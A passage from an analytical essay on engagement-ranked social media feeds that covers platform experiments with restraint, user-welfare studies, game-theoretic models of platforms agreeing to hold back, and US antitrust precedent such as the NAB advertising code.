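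Reports differ on what happened to total viewing time. Goodrow said it rose significantly, but Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported in 2012 that it had fallen along with views, even though the average time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. A 20% fall in views and a 17% rise in minutes per view would leave total viewing about 7% lower, so YouTube may have lost viewing time at first and made it up later. By 2015 the company said watch time had grown by 50% a year since the change, though smartphones and faster connections were also helping online video.

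After switching to watch time, YouTube never went back to ranking by views. But watch time is also a form of engagement, and YouTube said at the time that it wanted people to spend more time watching. The switch still made YouTube look worse next to Facebook, which by 2015 was reporting 4 billion video views a day, counting any video that someone saw for three seconds. YouTube had published no new figure for views since 2012.

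Critics said that optimising for watch time rewarded outlandish videos, Fortune (2019) reported. YouTube now also asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". The company says that demoting tabloid-style videos eventually raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months.

In 2019 YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos, such as those promoting conspiracy theories. As a result, people in the US spent 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. Many advertisers refuse to appear beside such videos, so YouTube lost less revenue than one might expect from the fall in viewing.

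In 2026 a YouTube director said the aim of YouTube's recommendation system was long-term user value, according to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*. YouTube does not seem to have said how much watch time it would give up for better survey answers, which would be a clearer test of restraint than a stated aim.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

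Late in 2017, Facebook began showing fewer viral videos. Zuckerberg told investors on the company's earnings call that changes of this kind had reduced time on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. That is roughly two minutes a day for each daily user.

Facebook kept growing despite this loss. WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) reported that daily users worldwide rose from 1.37 billion to 1.4 billion over the same period, and that the company's financial results showed growth of nearly 50% in a year. A company growing that fast can lose 5% of its users' time and still report record revenue, though it might have earned even more without the change.

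The Quint reported that Facebook's daily users in the United States and Canada also fell that quarter, and Zuckerberg said that changes to improve quality had contributed to declines in some places. Nieman Lab asked whether users had already been drifting away. If so, Facebook may have presented part of an unwelcome decline as a deliberate choice.

In January 2018 Facebook replaced one measure of engagement with another, as YouTube had in 2012. It began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), the measure that later weighed against Stepanov's proposal. MSI gave points for likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and took account of how close two people were. Zuckerberg said the change would be good for users' well-being. But according to a CNN report on internal documents, carried by KVIA, Facebook planned the change in December 2017, when engagement was falling,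 and it quickly helped.

The new measure favoured posts that provoked arguments. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that a divisive post had spread widely while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled, according to the newspaper article in the U.S. Congress record. Facebook's own researchers wrote that the change was making the News Feed "an angrier place", as CJR (2021) reported. Facebook defended the change, saying that partisan divisions had a much longer history, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*.

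Facebook measured little benefit to users. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal test in which the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. In 2021 Facebook partly reversed the change when it stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

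### Fewer notifications

Facebook's experiment with notifications is the best example of an early loss becoming a gain. The company sent some users only the few notifications it expected them to value most. These users visited Facebook less at first, but the data scientists let the test run for a year, and by the end these users were on Facebook more than people who got the usual number. The team's report, quoted in the blog post *Analytics at Meta* (2023), attributes this to people opening the app more often on their own when they were interrupted less.

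Notifications may be easier to cut than posts because they affect how often people open the app, not what they see in the feed.

Instagram avoided even the early loss of engagement by choosing more carefully which notifications to cut. It had been sending notifications that people were likely to click on, including many to people who would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) describes a model that instead estimates how much difference each notification would make. The new system sent substantially fewer notifications, and engagement did not decline.

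These results did not lead to lasting restraint. Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat and X all sent more notifications in January 2024 than in July 2023, and Instagram's increased the most, according to The Donut's *Social media is trying harder to get your attention* (2024), which summarises data reported by the *Wall Street Journal*. These totals don't show whether Meta dropped its earlier limits or kept them and added new kinds of notification. Instagram was still working on the problem in 2025, when Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) described a system for demoting repetitive notifications. Meta planned to make the demotion stronger as a user receives more of them.

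### Instagram's optional changes

After its tests showed that hiding like counts reduced engagement, Meta offered it only as an option. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal study in which hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by only 2% and had no effect on general well-being.

The chronological feed that Instagram brought back in 2022 is also only an option. Few people use such options, partly because of how platforms present them. At Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, one company reported that prompts and more visible buttons had increased use of its feed controls by as much as ten times.

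Making a chronological feed the default would sacrifice much more engagement, and the loss does not seem to shrink over time. In a 2018 test of a partly chronological feed, time spent on Facebook was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. Research published in 2022 found that people in Twitter's chronological group, which began in 2016, were seeing about 38% fewer posts a day. Retention was also lower in the groups that platforms kept for years, where any improvement large enough to make up for such losses should have appeared.

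Facebook's engagement had been falling for years before the company began adding recommended posts, according to Social Media Today, so it would be even harder for Facebook to make a feed without them the default.

### Pinterest and signs that people will return

Pinterest lets people save pictures and links to collections. Its staff helped write the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which recommends that platforms make more use of surveys and quality signals. Pinterest's published experiments, however, mostly test better ways of using engagement.

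*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) looks at what people do on Pinterest before they become regular users. After allowing for how many pins people had seen, it found that more clicks on pins went with fewer return visits, while saving pins and exploring related ones still predicted that people would come back. Without that adjustment, clicks seemed to predict more frequent visits, but only because heavy users click more on everything. These are correlations, so encouraging people to save more pins would not necessarily make them return.

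*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) gives somewhat stronger evidence, from an experiment in which Pinterest ranked related pins partly by how likely users were to revisit them. People saved more pins, time in the app rose by 0.39%, and the number of active users rose by about 0.1%, so Pinterest did not have to accept a loss first.

This fits what other platforms told Cunningham and colleagues, which is that actions that take some effort or show a clear intention, such as writing a longer comment or bookmarking a post, tend to predict retention better than quick ones. Saving is also central to how people use Pinterest, so a ranking that encourages it suits the business. An app that people open mainly to pass the time may have no equally useful signal.

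### Mastodon and Bluesky

Mastodon, a network of separately run servers, shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order and carries no ads. It gained more than 2 million active users in the month after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, but most soon left. Birchler (2026), in *Why does this chart just go down?*, counts 10.5 million accounts in October 2026, up from 3.6 million just before the takeover. Monthly users, at about 730,000, were only 56% above their pre-takeover level and still declining. Birchler estimates that 3% to 5% of those who joined after the takeover are still there.

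Bluesky is larger but has also lost active users. It had 48.0 million registered accounts on 2 December 2026, according to bskycheck's *Bluesky statistics*, but bskycheck's *Bluesky this week* (2026) counted only 2.7 million active accounts in the week of 9 November. The Desk's *Bluesky experiences cooling period after catering to progressive viewpoints* (2026) reports higher estimates from the data company Similarweb, with 10.4 million monthly app users in June, down 27% in a year, and about 3 million daily users in July.

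The feeds may not be the cause of these declines. Threads, Meta's competing app, has a ranked feed by default, and *A decentralized rival gained 10 million users in two months* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it had more than 147 million daily users. But the market-research firm Apptopia estimated in 2026 that daily use of Threads had fallen 61% from its peak in October 2024, and Platformer's *Are the Twitter clones in trouble?* concludes that text-based networks do not appear to be growing overall. Apptopia's estimate is hard to reconcile with Rojas's figure. If Apptopia is right, daily use of Threads fell despite its engagement-ranked feed.

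Both small networks also have disadvantages unrelated to ranking. New Mastodon users have to choose a server, and many of their friends are elsewhere. In *What's Next at Bluesky*, Benzer (January 2026) acknowledged that some people had tried the app and not stayed. He wrote that Bluesky still lacked basic features such as drafts, and that only about six people worked full time on the app's features.

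Bluesky has also moved towards recommendations. In 2023 it introduced a default feed called Discover, which mixes posts from followed accounts with trending posts, according to Tubefilter's *Decentralized Twitter alternative Bluesky rolls out an optional Discover feed* (2023). Benzer promised a dedicated team to improve it. Users can choose other feeds or build their own, and some of these use engagement too. Willison (2026) describes one that recommends posts liked by people with similar tastes, which its creator runs from a living-room gaming PC for $30 a month. Even when a platform doesn't rank by engagement, some of its users may want a feed that does.

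A small service can survive with far fewer users than Instagram would need, especially if it sells no ads and has few staff. It can also influence a larger rival. After Bluesky grew in late 2024, Threads tested letting users make the feed of followed accounts their default, and said it would give those accounts more weight in its ranked feed. Competition can therefore push a platform away from maximising engagement, at least when a rival is attracting its users with a feed less focused on engagement.

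### When an early loss turns into a gain

The companies that benefited had mostly removed things users disliked, such as misleading videos and excessive notifications. Where this improves retention, a company gains even without an agreement with its rivals. The evidence is much less encouraging for changes that remove posts people want to see.

Newer evidence suggests that early losses seldom turn into gains. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that long-run results usually point in the same direction as short-run ones, and that published research exaggerates the exceptions because they are more interesting. In 200 tests at Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time.

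Changes to the quality or relevance of what users see were one of the main exceptions. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, once gave some people worse results on purpose. Those users put more effort into refining their searches, which could look like higher engagement, but they gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often. A company that improved its results might see less activity at first and more visits later.

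The Netflix comparison also stops at two months, whereas Facebook's notification experiment needed up to a year to show a gain. On social media, according to the workshop, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect builds smoothly, a two-week test shows only about 30% of it. A test that short could equally hide an eventual gain from a better feed or most of the damage from a worse one.

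Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies, which can choose what to publish. Meta's data scientists wrote about the notification experiment because they wanted others to learn from it, and Goodrow described YouTube's switch after it had succeeded. A lawsuit revealed the figures on hidden likes, and leaked documents revealed much of what is known about MSI. Other companies may have tried restraint and lost users without reporting it.

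Sigerson and colleagues note that teams usually end ordinary experiments early when the results are very bad, so the companies' own records include few long experiments on changes that started with a large loss. Some of the abandoned changes might have made up their losses within a year, but nobody tested them for long enough to find out.

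## Whether users would be better off if every platform changed

Forcing every platform to change its feed makes sense only if users would gain from it, and their behaviour is a reason to doubt that they would. People use these feeds voluntarily, and they spend less time on an app when the company removes the ranking. Instagram and X already offer a chronological feed, but few people choose such options. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, which treats people's choices as better evidence of what they want than their answers to surveys.

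### What people's choices show

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reasoned this way in the FTC's case against Meta. The FTC argued that Meta had let its apps get worse, and cited surveys in which users asked for more posts from friends. The court answered that users' behavior contradicted the surveys, because extra posts from friends had hardly changed how long they spent on Facebook, whereas Reels had greatly increased how long they spent on Instagram. The court found it impossible to believe that users would prefer the Facebook and Instagram of ten years ago.

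It also had reasons to distrust surveys. Meta regularly asks users how satisfied they are with its apps and whether the apps are good for the world. The scores rose when Zuckerberg announced that he would give away much of his wealth, and they vary widely between countries where the apps are identical. Meta's executives testified that the scores mostly follow news coverage. The executives had an interest in playing down bad scores, but the rise after Zuckerberg's announcement supports their testimony, because the announcement did not improve the apps.

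However, these choices show what people do when one thing changes and everything else stays the same. Instagram users without Reels could still open TikTok. A Meta witness said that if the company offered a frozen, older version of its app today, "we would just be crushed". That may well be true of a company that stops changing its app while its rivals keep changing theirs, but it isn't evidence of what users would think if all the apps were different. Today's apps also differ from those of ten years ago in much more than ranking. The court left open the possibility that Meta's apps had improved but were still worse than they would be with more competition.

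Someone's use of an app can also be a poor guide to what they want if they have trouble stopping, or if they use it only because their friends do.

### Habit and self-control

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, tested for habit and weak self-control in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. They paid some people to cut their social media use for a limited time, and let some set limits on their own future screen time. People who had been paid kept using social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly habitual. The limits also reduced use substantially, though people who were already spending as much time as they wanted would have had no reason to set limits that restricted them.

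The estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use comes from fitting an economic model to these results, so it depends on the model as well as the data. It also implies that about two-thirds of use would remain if people had perfect self-control, so the objection from revealed preference is partly right.

The experiment also suggests that people pay little attention to how habits form and only partly recognise their self-control problems. Much like the naive users in models of competition, they may not avoid an app that will take more of their time than they intend. *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that up to 60% of social media users have self-control problems of this kind.

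### Paying to switch an app off for everyone

People with perfect self-control might still use an app they wish did not exist. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) tested this for TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 US college students. They first asked each student how much money it would take to give up the app for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked how much it would take if all the other participants at the same university were also invited to quit for money. Finally, they asked how much the student would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants at the university to lose the app together.

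The students had a financial reason to answer honestly. For the choice about their own account, the researchers would later pick a payment at random and offer it only to students whose answers showed they would accept it. A student who asked for too much could miss a payment worth taking, and one who asked for too little could leave the app for less than it was worth to them.

The table gives the average value students put on four weeks of the app. A negative figure means they would pay to have it switched off.

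| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users giving it up alone | $55 | $47 |
| Users giving it up when other participants are also asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Users and all other participants losing it together | −$24 | −$6 |
| The same, with students who don't use the app included in the average | −$43 | −$9 |

The first row fits the court's reasoning, since about 90% of users wanted money to leave. The third row shows why that doesn't prove they benefit from the app. Suppose life with no TikTok on campus is worth $0 to users. They would pay $24 to get there, so using TikTok with everyone else is worth −$24. They would need $55 to give it up alone, so being the only one without it is worth −$79 (−24 − 55). The average user is choosing the less bad of these two options, and no one can get a campus without TikTok by leaving alone. For Instagram, the same calculation gives −$6 for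 using it and −$53 for being the only one without it.

Among users who wanted the app gone, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said fear of missing out was their main reason for staying. Bursztyn and colleagues use the term "product market trap" for this situation, which is a Nash equilibrium among users.

Users disagreed a lot around these averages. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the app's presence on campus, but only 46% of Instagram users did, and Instagram's average of −$6 is close to zero. The first version of the study, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), reported larger negative values, −$28 for TikTok and −$10 for Instagram, and press reports still quote the −$28.

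These shares don't match well with the students' answers to a simpler question, whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would, far fewer than would pay for the four-week shutdown. A month's break with classmates may appeal to people who would not want the app to disappear. But 57% of Instagram users preferred a world without it, more than would pay for its shutdown.

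Students might also have doubted that the joint shutdown would happen. The researchers said they would carry it out if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and students estimated the chance of the Instagram shutdown at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on having the app around, so disbelief probably does not explain the result.

As a check, Bursztyn and colleagues asked students the same questions about map apps. The students wanted to keep them, and only 5% preferred a world without them. A general dislike of technology companies is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the check doesn't rule out a dislike of seeing other people absorbed in TikTok, which people are unlikely to feel about map apps.

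The results apply most clearly to students, whose friends are often on the same campus and the same apps. Bursztyn and colleagues expect older adults to worry less about missing out. Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that arranges for groups to take breaks from social media together, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

### Contests for status

A platform's design can increase the pressure to join. In *Bad Networks*, the economists Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton model how a harmful network grows. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Why social media platforms thrive (despite making users worse off)*, the model has "instigators", who join early for visibility and status, and "resistors", who dislike the platform but join once staying away becomes worse for them than joining.

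As an illustration, suppose a year group has 100 students. Ten join a platform whatever the others do, 30 more join once ten are there, and the last 60 join once 40 are there. All 100 end up on the platform, even if most of them would rather the platform had never started. Without the first ten, nobody joins. A few enthusiasts can therefore set off growth that makes most people worse off.

Whether the network does harm depends on how much the platform makes people care about their standing compared with others. On a service such as Slack or Dropbox, standing matters little and users benefit from each other's presence. Where everyone can see likes, views and follower counts, people put effort into competing for status. One person's gain is another's loss, so the effort doesn't benefit the group. But the competition makes people who stay out worse off, so the network grows. Even a platform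 with no rivals can therefore gain from intensifying the competition.

Hiding like counts would remove one part of this contest, but the evidence on whether it helps users is mixed. UNSW BusinessThink mentions research in which hiding the counts reduced loneliness and negative feelings, whereas Meta's internal study found no effect on general well-being.

People can also be worse off because of what others post to become popular. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026) models users who post a more popular opinion than the one they hold. Each user gains approval this way, but their real opinion disappears from the platform. These users then all see more posts they disagree with, and can end up worse off than if everyone had posted their real opinion.

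Once a harmful network is established, a small charge may not make anyone leave. The average TikTok user in the student experiment would not leave on their own to avoid a $20 charge for four weeks, because leaving would mean a loss they value at $55. Akerlof, Holden and Thornton conclude that breaking up such a network may take a very high tax or a ban. Breaking it up would also take the platform away from those who like it, including the 40% of TikTok users in the experiment who did not put a negative value on its presence.

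### How people felt after leaving

The student experiment measured what people expected to gain or lose, whereas *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) measured how people felt after they had left. The study was part of the same 2020 election project as the chronological-feed experiment. Academics and Meta staff recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27% of these users $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Participants reported, before and after, how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks.

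Leaving Facebook improved an index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook improvement would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of the index to about the 52nd. The average effect across both platforms and all three feelings is equivalent to about 4 people in 100 going from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve well-being by about 0.27 standard deviations on average, four to seven times as much as leaving either platform.

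The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain because it misses the significance threshold the researchers set in advance, after adjustment for the number of outcomes they tested.

Some groups may have gained more than others. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice the gain of any other group of Instagram users. Among people who left Facebook, the gains were larger for those over 35. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so they are better treated as leads for further research. Heavy users did not gain detectably more than light users, although one might expect them to if time on the platform were the main cause of harm.

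Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited finished the study, and those willing to leave for $25 a week may not be typical. The study also ran in the weeks before an election, which were an unusual time. But it was about 20 times larger than any earlier experiment. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments, with an average improvement of 0.11 standard deviations after giving more weight to the more precise results.

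People also felt slightly better after leaving an app on their own, even though the students wanted about $50 to do so. Both findings can hold, because someone can feel less anxious and still miss invitations, news and entertainment. But some people may overestimate how much they will miss an app. If so, the prices in the student experiment overstate how much people lose by leaving.

Hardly any of the improvement can have come from spending less time on the phone. Among the participants whose phones were tracked, about a quarter of the total, leaving Facebook cut Facebook use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9 minutes. Leaving Instagram cut Instagram use by 20 minutes a day and had no detectable effect on total app use. Participants in the payment experiment spent more of the freed time off the phone, so that share may depend on the period and on who takes part.

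Users therefore seem to have felt slightly better after replacing Instagram with other apps, many of which also rank by engagement. A joint change would alter those apps too. It might help users more, because they would no longer swap one absorbing feed for another, or less, because they would still be using Instagram. We can't tell which from the experiment.

### A trap among users and a trap among platforms

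A student may stay on Instagram because her friends do, and Instagram may keep infinite scroll because TikTok does. The first is a trap among users and the second a trap among platforms, and either can exist without the other. Ichihashi and Kim's model has several competing platforms but only one user, so friends can't be what keeps that user on a platform. The trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe needs many users but can arise with a single platform.

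A remedy for one trap can therefore leave the other in place. If every platform dropped infinite scroll, the student would still need Instagram to hear about parties. If her whole year group left Instagram for a month, the companies would still compete for everyone else's time and would have no reason to change their feeds. A trap among users has little to do with ranking, since luxury goods can create a similar one. In a survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, 44% of people who had bought luxury brands for themselves said they would prefer a world without those brands.

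The two traps can still make each other worse. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, users limit how addictive a platform becomes by threatening to leave, and that threat is weaker when leaving means losing touch with friends. In the earlier example with two platforms, addictiveness settled at 0.168, where the user gets the same from using both as from dropping one. Suppose, as an extension that is not in the paper, that dropping a platform now costs the user an extra 0.1 because friends are still there. The stable point becomes

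2 × (1 − e^−(0.5 − d)) = 1 − e^−(1 − d) − 0.1

and addictiveness rises to about 0.264. The user's payoff falls from 0.565 to 0.421, a loss of 0.144, even though the user stays on both platforms and never pays the 0.1.

If a rule set addictiveness at zero on both platforms, the user's payoff would be 0.787 with or without the cost of missing out. The user would gain 0.366 from the rule with that cost and 0.222 without it. In this example, the case for a joint change is therefore stronger when missing out makes it hard to leave, even though the change would not make leaving any easier.

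Companies can also make it harder to stay away. Bursztyn and colleagues note that TikTok hides comments, and X hides full threads, from people without an account. They suggest that notifications and recommendations may also favour what people most fear missing. A rule against such practices might ease both traps, but a rule about the order of posts might do little for people who stay because of their friends.

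### What a different feed would change

Most of these studies put a value on leaving a platform, but after a joint change people would still be using the same platforms, with different feeds. If people feel worse because they compare themselves with friends, changing the ranking may not help much. Allcott and colleagues cite a larger effect than their own experiment found, from research that compared US colleges as Facebook reached them in 2004 and 2005. Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. It had no news feed then, so engagement ranking cannot have been the cause. Today's feeds might add to the harm, but removing the ranking would not necessarily remove the harm that predates it.

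Evidence from changes to the feed itself is more limited. Facebook's survey on "meaningful social interactions" found no difference in well-being, but both feeds it compared ranked posts by some form of engagement.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* compares how Twitter users rated posts from their own engagement-ranked feed with how they rated posts that a chronological feed would have shown them. The ranked feed contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but they did not prefer the political posts that the ranking had picked.

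This suggests that users would gain more if platforms changed how they rank political posts than if they all went back to chronological order, which would also remove choices that users like. But the study measured reactions to single posts, and people might feel differently after months with another feed.

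## Why companies do not simply agree to stop

In part of Ichihashi and Kim's model, a common cap on addictive features raises every platform's profit. Real platforms in that position would have a reason to agree on a cap and would not need a government to impose one, yet no such cap exists.

The economist Thomas Schelling discussed a similar puzzle in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). In 1969, after a stick badly injured Boston player Teddy Green's head, *Newsweek* looked at why professional ice hockey players still didn't wear helmets. One player said it was foolish not to wear one, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Another Boston player, Don Awrey, announced that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that television viewers knew he hadn't.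 According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players who voted in secret ballots almost always favoured a helmet rule.

Hockey players gave several reasons for not wearing helmets, including vanity, fear of ridicule and a belief that helmets made them play worse. A rule requiring helmets would remove some of these concerns, as well as the disadvantage of being the only player to wear one. Schelling points out that a player who chooses to wear a helmet can look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Similarly, investors might see a fall in the time users spend on one company's platform as a sign of failure, but they would have less reason to if a rule had lowered it on every platform.

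Platforms have no equivalent of a hockey league that can make the rule for everyone. They also cannot see how their rivals rank posts, so they could not tell who was breaking the rule as a referee can.

### When a promise can hold

In a prisoner's dilemma that happens only once, each company gains by breaking a promise to hold back. But companies compete for years, so one that breaks a promise may lose out later. Game theorists call this a repeated game.

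In the earlier two-platform example, each platform gets 0.5 per period while both hold back. A platform that breaks the agreement gets 0.554 until its rival reacts. If the rival then stops holding back for good, both get 0.47 per period. The platform that broke the agreement therefore gains 0.054 once and loses 0.03 in every later period.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the company values future profit. The discount factor, written δ, is what a profit of 1 in the next period is worth today. The two options are worth

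keeping the agreement: 0.5 ÷ (1 − δ)

breaking it: 0.554 + 0.47δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Keeping it is at least as good when 0.084δ ≥ 0.054, so δ must be at least about 0.64.

If the rival takes longer to notice, the platform that cheats collects 0.554 for longer. With a delay of T periods, the condition becomes δᵀ ≥ 0.64, so the threshold for δ rises with T.

| Periods before the rival reacts | Lowest discount factor at which restraint lasts |
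|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.96 |

These thresholds are easier to meet than they look if the periods are short. A company that discounts future profit at 10% a year would keep this agreement even if a breach took four and a half years to detect. Ordinary impatience is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle.

But the discount factor also has to allow for the chance that the agreement will collapse anyway, perhaps because a new app arrives. If that chance is 30% a year, profit a year away is worth about 0.636 times as much as profit today (0.7 ÷ 1.1), just below the threshold. The agreement would then hold if rivals noticed a breach within three months, but not if they took a year.

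Even above the threshold, restraint is only one possible outcome. If each company expects the other to keep its addictive features, both will keep them, however patient they are.

### Why rivals would struggle to spot a breach

Schelling notes that discipline usually depends on whether people can observe each other's choices or only the total effect. Anyone can open a rival's app and check whether it has infinite scroll, autoplay or visible like counts. Ranking is much harder to check because every user sees a different feed, and a company may be testing many versions at once.

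Publishing the formula helps only a little. X changed the weight of a like within months of publishing its formula. Readers also cannot tell from the weights how the models behind the predictions have changed.

A company can estimate how long people spend on a rival's app, but that time can also rise for other reasons, such as a school holiday or a popular new video format. In the two-platform example, a full return to the addictive version would take a sixth of the other platform's attention, which would be easy to notice. An increase of 0.01 in addictiveness would take only 1%, and a company could make one such change after another. If the other company retaliated whenever its own figures dipped, it would eventually end the agreement over a dip that had another cause.

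The companies could hire an auditor. European law already requires audits of the largest platforms and gives researchers some access to their data. But an auditor needs a definition of a breach, which would be hard to write because a company could follow the agreed rules and still pursue engagement in other ways. It could cut the weight on predicted comments, as agreed, and then train its "worth my time" model in a way that favoured the same posts. It could also keep to the agreed ranking and send more notifications.

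### Companies outside the agreement

An agreement doesn't always need every company to join. Schelling uses k for the size of the smallest group whose members gain by holding back together, even though those who stay out gain more.

Suppose five equal companies would each earn 20 if none had a certain addictive feature. A company that adds the feature spends 3 to run it and takes 2 from each of the other four.

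| Companies that hold back | Profit of each one that holds back | Profit of each one that does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17 |
| 3 | 16 | 23 |
| 4 | 18 | 25 |
| 5 | 20 | – |

In this example, k, the smallest number of companies that gain by holding back together, is 4. If four companies hold back, they earn 18 each, compared with 17 with no agreement, while the fifth earns 25 at their expense. If only three held back, they would be better off abandoning the agreement.

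Now suppose a sixth company enters with the feature and brings 20 of new business. The four that hold back each lose another 2 to the newcomer, which leaves each with 16. They would still get 17 each if everyone used the feature, so their agreement is no longer worth keeping unless another company joins it.

Schelling makes the same point about whaling. If enough ships hunt without limit, no group of whalers, however large, can gain by restraining itself. When a group does hold back, the ships outside it catch more. Similarly, milder feeds on the established platforms could leave more of users' time for a newcomer to win. If Facebook, YouTube and Snapchat had agreed on a limit in 2017, they would have been competing with TikTok in the United States a year later.

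### Why companies would disagree on the limit

These examples use identical companies, which would all want the same cap. Real platforms would be hurt by different limits. A limit on recommendations would threaten most of what TikTok offers. Snapchat, which many people use for messaging, might accept that limit more easily than one on notifications. Each company therefore has a reason to propose the rule that hurts its rivals most.

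A company can reject a cap on engagement optimisation even if the cap would raise the companies' combined profit. Suppose two platforms each earn 0.47 without a cap. With one, the first would earn 0.58 and the second 0.42, because users prefer the first platform when both feeds are milder. The total would rise from 0.94 to 1, but the second platform would refuse because it would earn less. The first could pay it 0.07 a period to agree, which would leave both better off than without a cap. But paying a competitor to hold back is the kind of evidence antitrust authorities look for when they suspect a cartel.

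### Television's limits on advertising

US antitrust law would be a problem even without such payments. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, so companies cannot defend them by explaining their reasons. Courts judge others under the "rule of reason", based on whether they promote or suppress competition.

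The closest precedent for a cap on addictive features comes from television. From 1952 the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) ran a code that limited advertising. Stations affiliated to a network could show up to nine and a half minutes of commercials an hour in prime time and 16 minutes at other times. The code also limited how often stations could interrupt a programme, and banned commercials of under a minute that promoted more than one product. By 1978 over 65% of commercial stations had signed up, and they accounted for about 85% of viewing. The NAB monitored them and could suspend any that broke the rules, taking away their right to display a seal of good practice.

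The government sued in 1979, arguing that the limits raised the price of advertising. Judge Greene (1982), in *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters*, held that only the rule on multiple products was illegal per se, because it forced some advertisers to buy more time than they wanted. The limits on minutes and interruptions needed a trial. Broadcasters used scarce frequencies and had a legal duty to serve the public, so the supply of advertising might have been limited even without the code. But the time limits would be unlawful if they had more than a trivial effect on prices.

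That trial never took place, so no court decided whether a shared limit on advertising minutes was illegal. The NAB agreed to drop all three sets of rules and not to adopt similar ones. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1982) put the settlement into effect that November without an admission of guilt.

If platforms agreed to a cap that reduced the total time people spent on their apps by 10%, and still showed the same number of ads per minute, they would have 10% fewer ads to sell. Advertisers could argue that competitors had restricted supply and pushed up the price. A cap that only moved time between platforms would be less open to this argument.

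Greene also rejected the defence that the NAB's code was voluntary, citing the NAB's monitoring and an official's remark that the power to expel stations helped keep them in line. For platforms, the monitoring and punishment that would make a promise credible would also help prove that it was a binding agreement. Leaving out the penalties would not necessarily make the agreement legal, since earlier rulings had found that subtler pressure can be just as effective.

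Evidence that a cap would be profitable could count against the companies too. The government tried to show an anticompetitive purpose by quoting the NAB's manual, which said that self-regulation supported its members' sales departments. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, the extra profit comes from not having to pay for addictive features, which is a more innocent source than higher prices. But the companies would have to persuade a court that this was where their gain came from.

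### Whether safety is a defence

The Supreme Court has rejected an argument similar to one platforms might make, that a cap protects their users. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), which Greene relied on, the engineers' society had barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to cost-cutting and poor workmanship. The Court held that these consequences were irrelevant even if the society could prove them. Companies cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition is harmful in itself, and only Congress can make an exception.

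This is a serious problem for the claim about engagement ranking, which blames competition for making feeds worse. Companies would do better to argue that their agreement improves competition. Greene accepted that common standards can improve competition when they help customers compare products. A shared way of measuring compulsive use would fit that argument better than a shared limit, provided each company remained free to choose its own feed.

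### The advertisers' group that closed

A more recent dispute shows how legal risk can end cooperation before a court has ruled. The World Federation of Advertisers set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to develop common standards for keeping ads away from harmful content. In August 2024 X sued, alleging that advertisers had used the group to organise a boycott that cost the company billions of dollars. Two days later GARM said it would halt its activities because it could not afford to fight the case (Webster, 2024, *The 'ad cartel' Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*).

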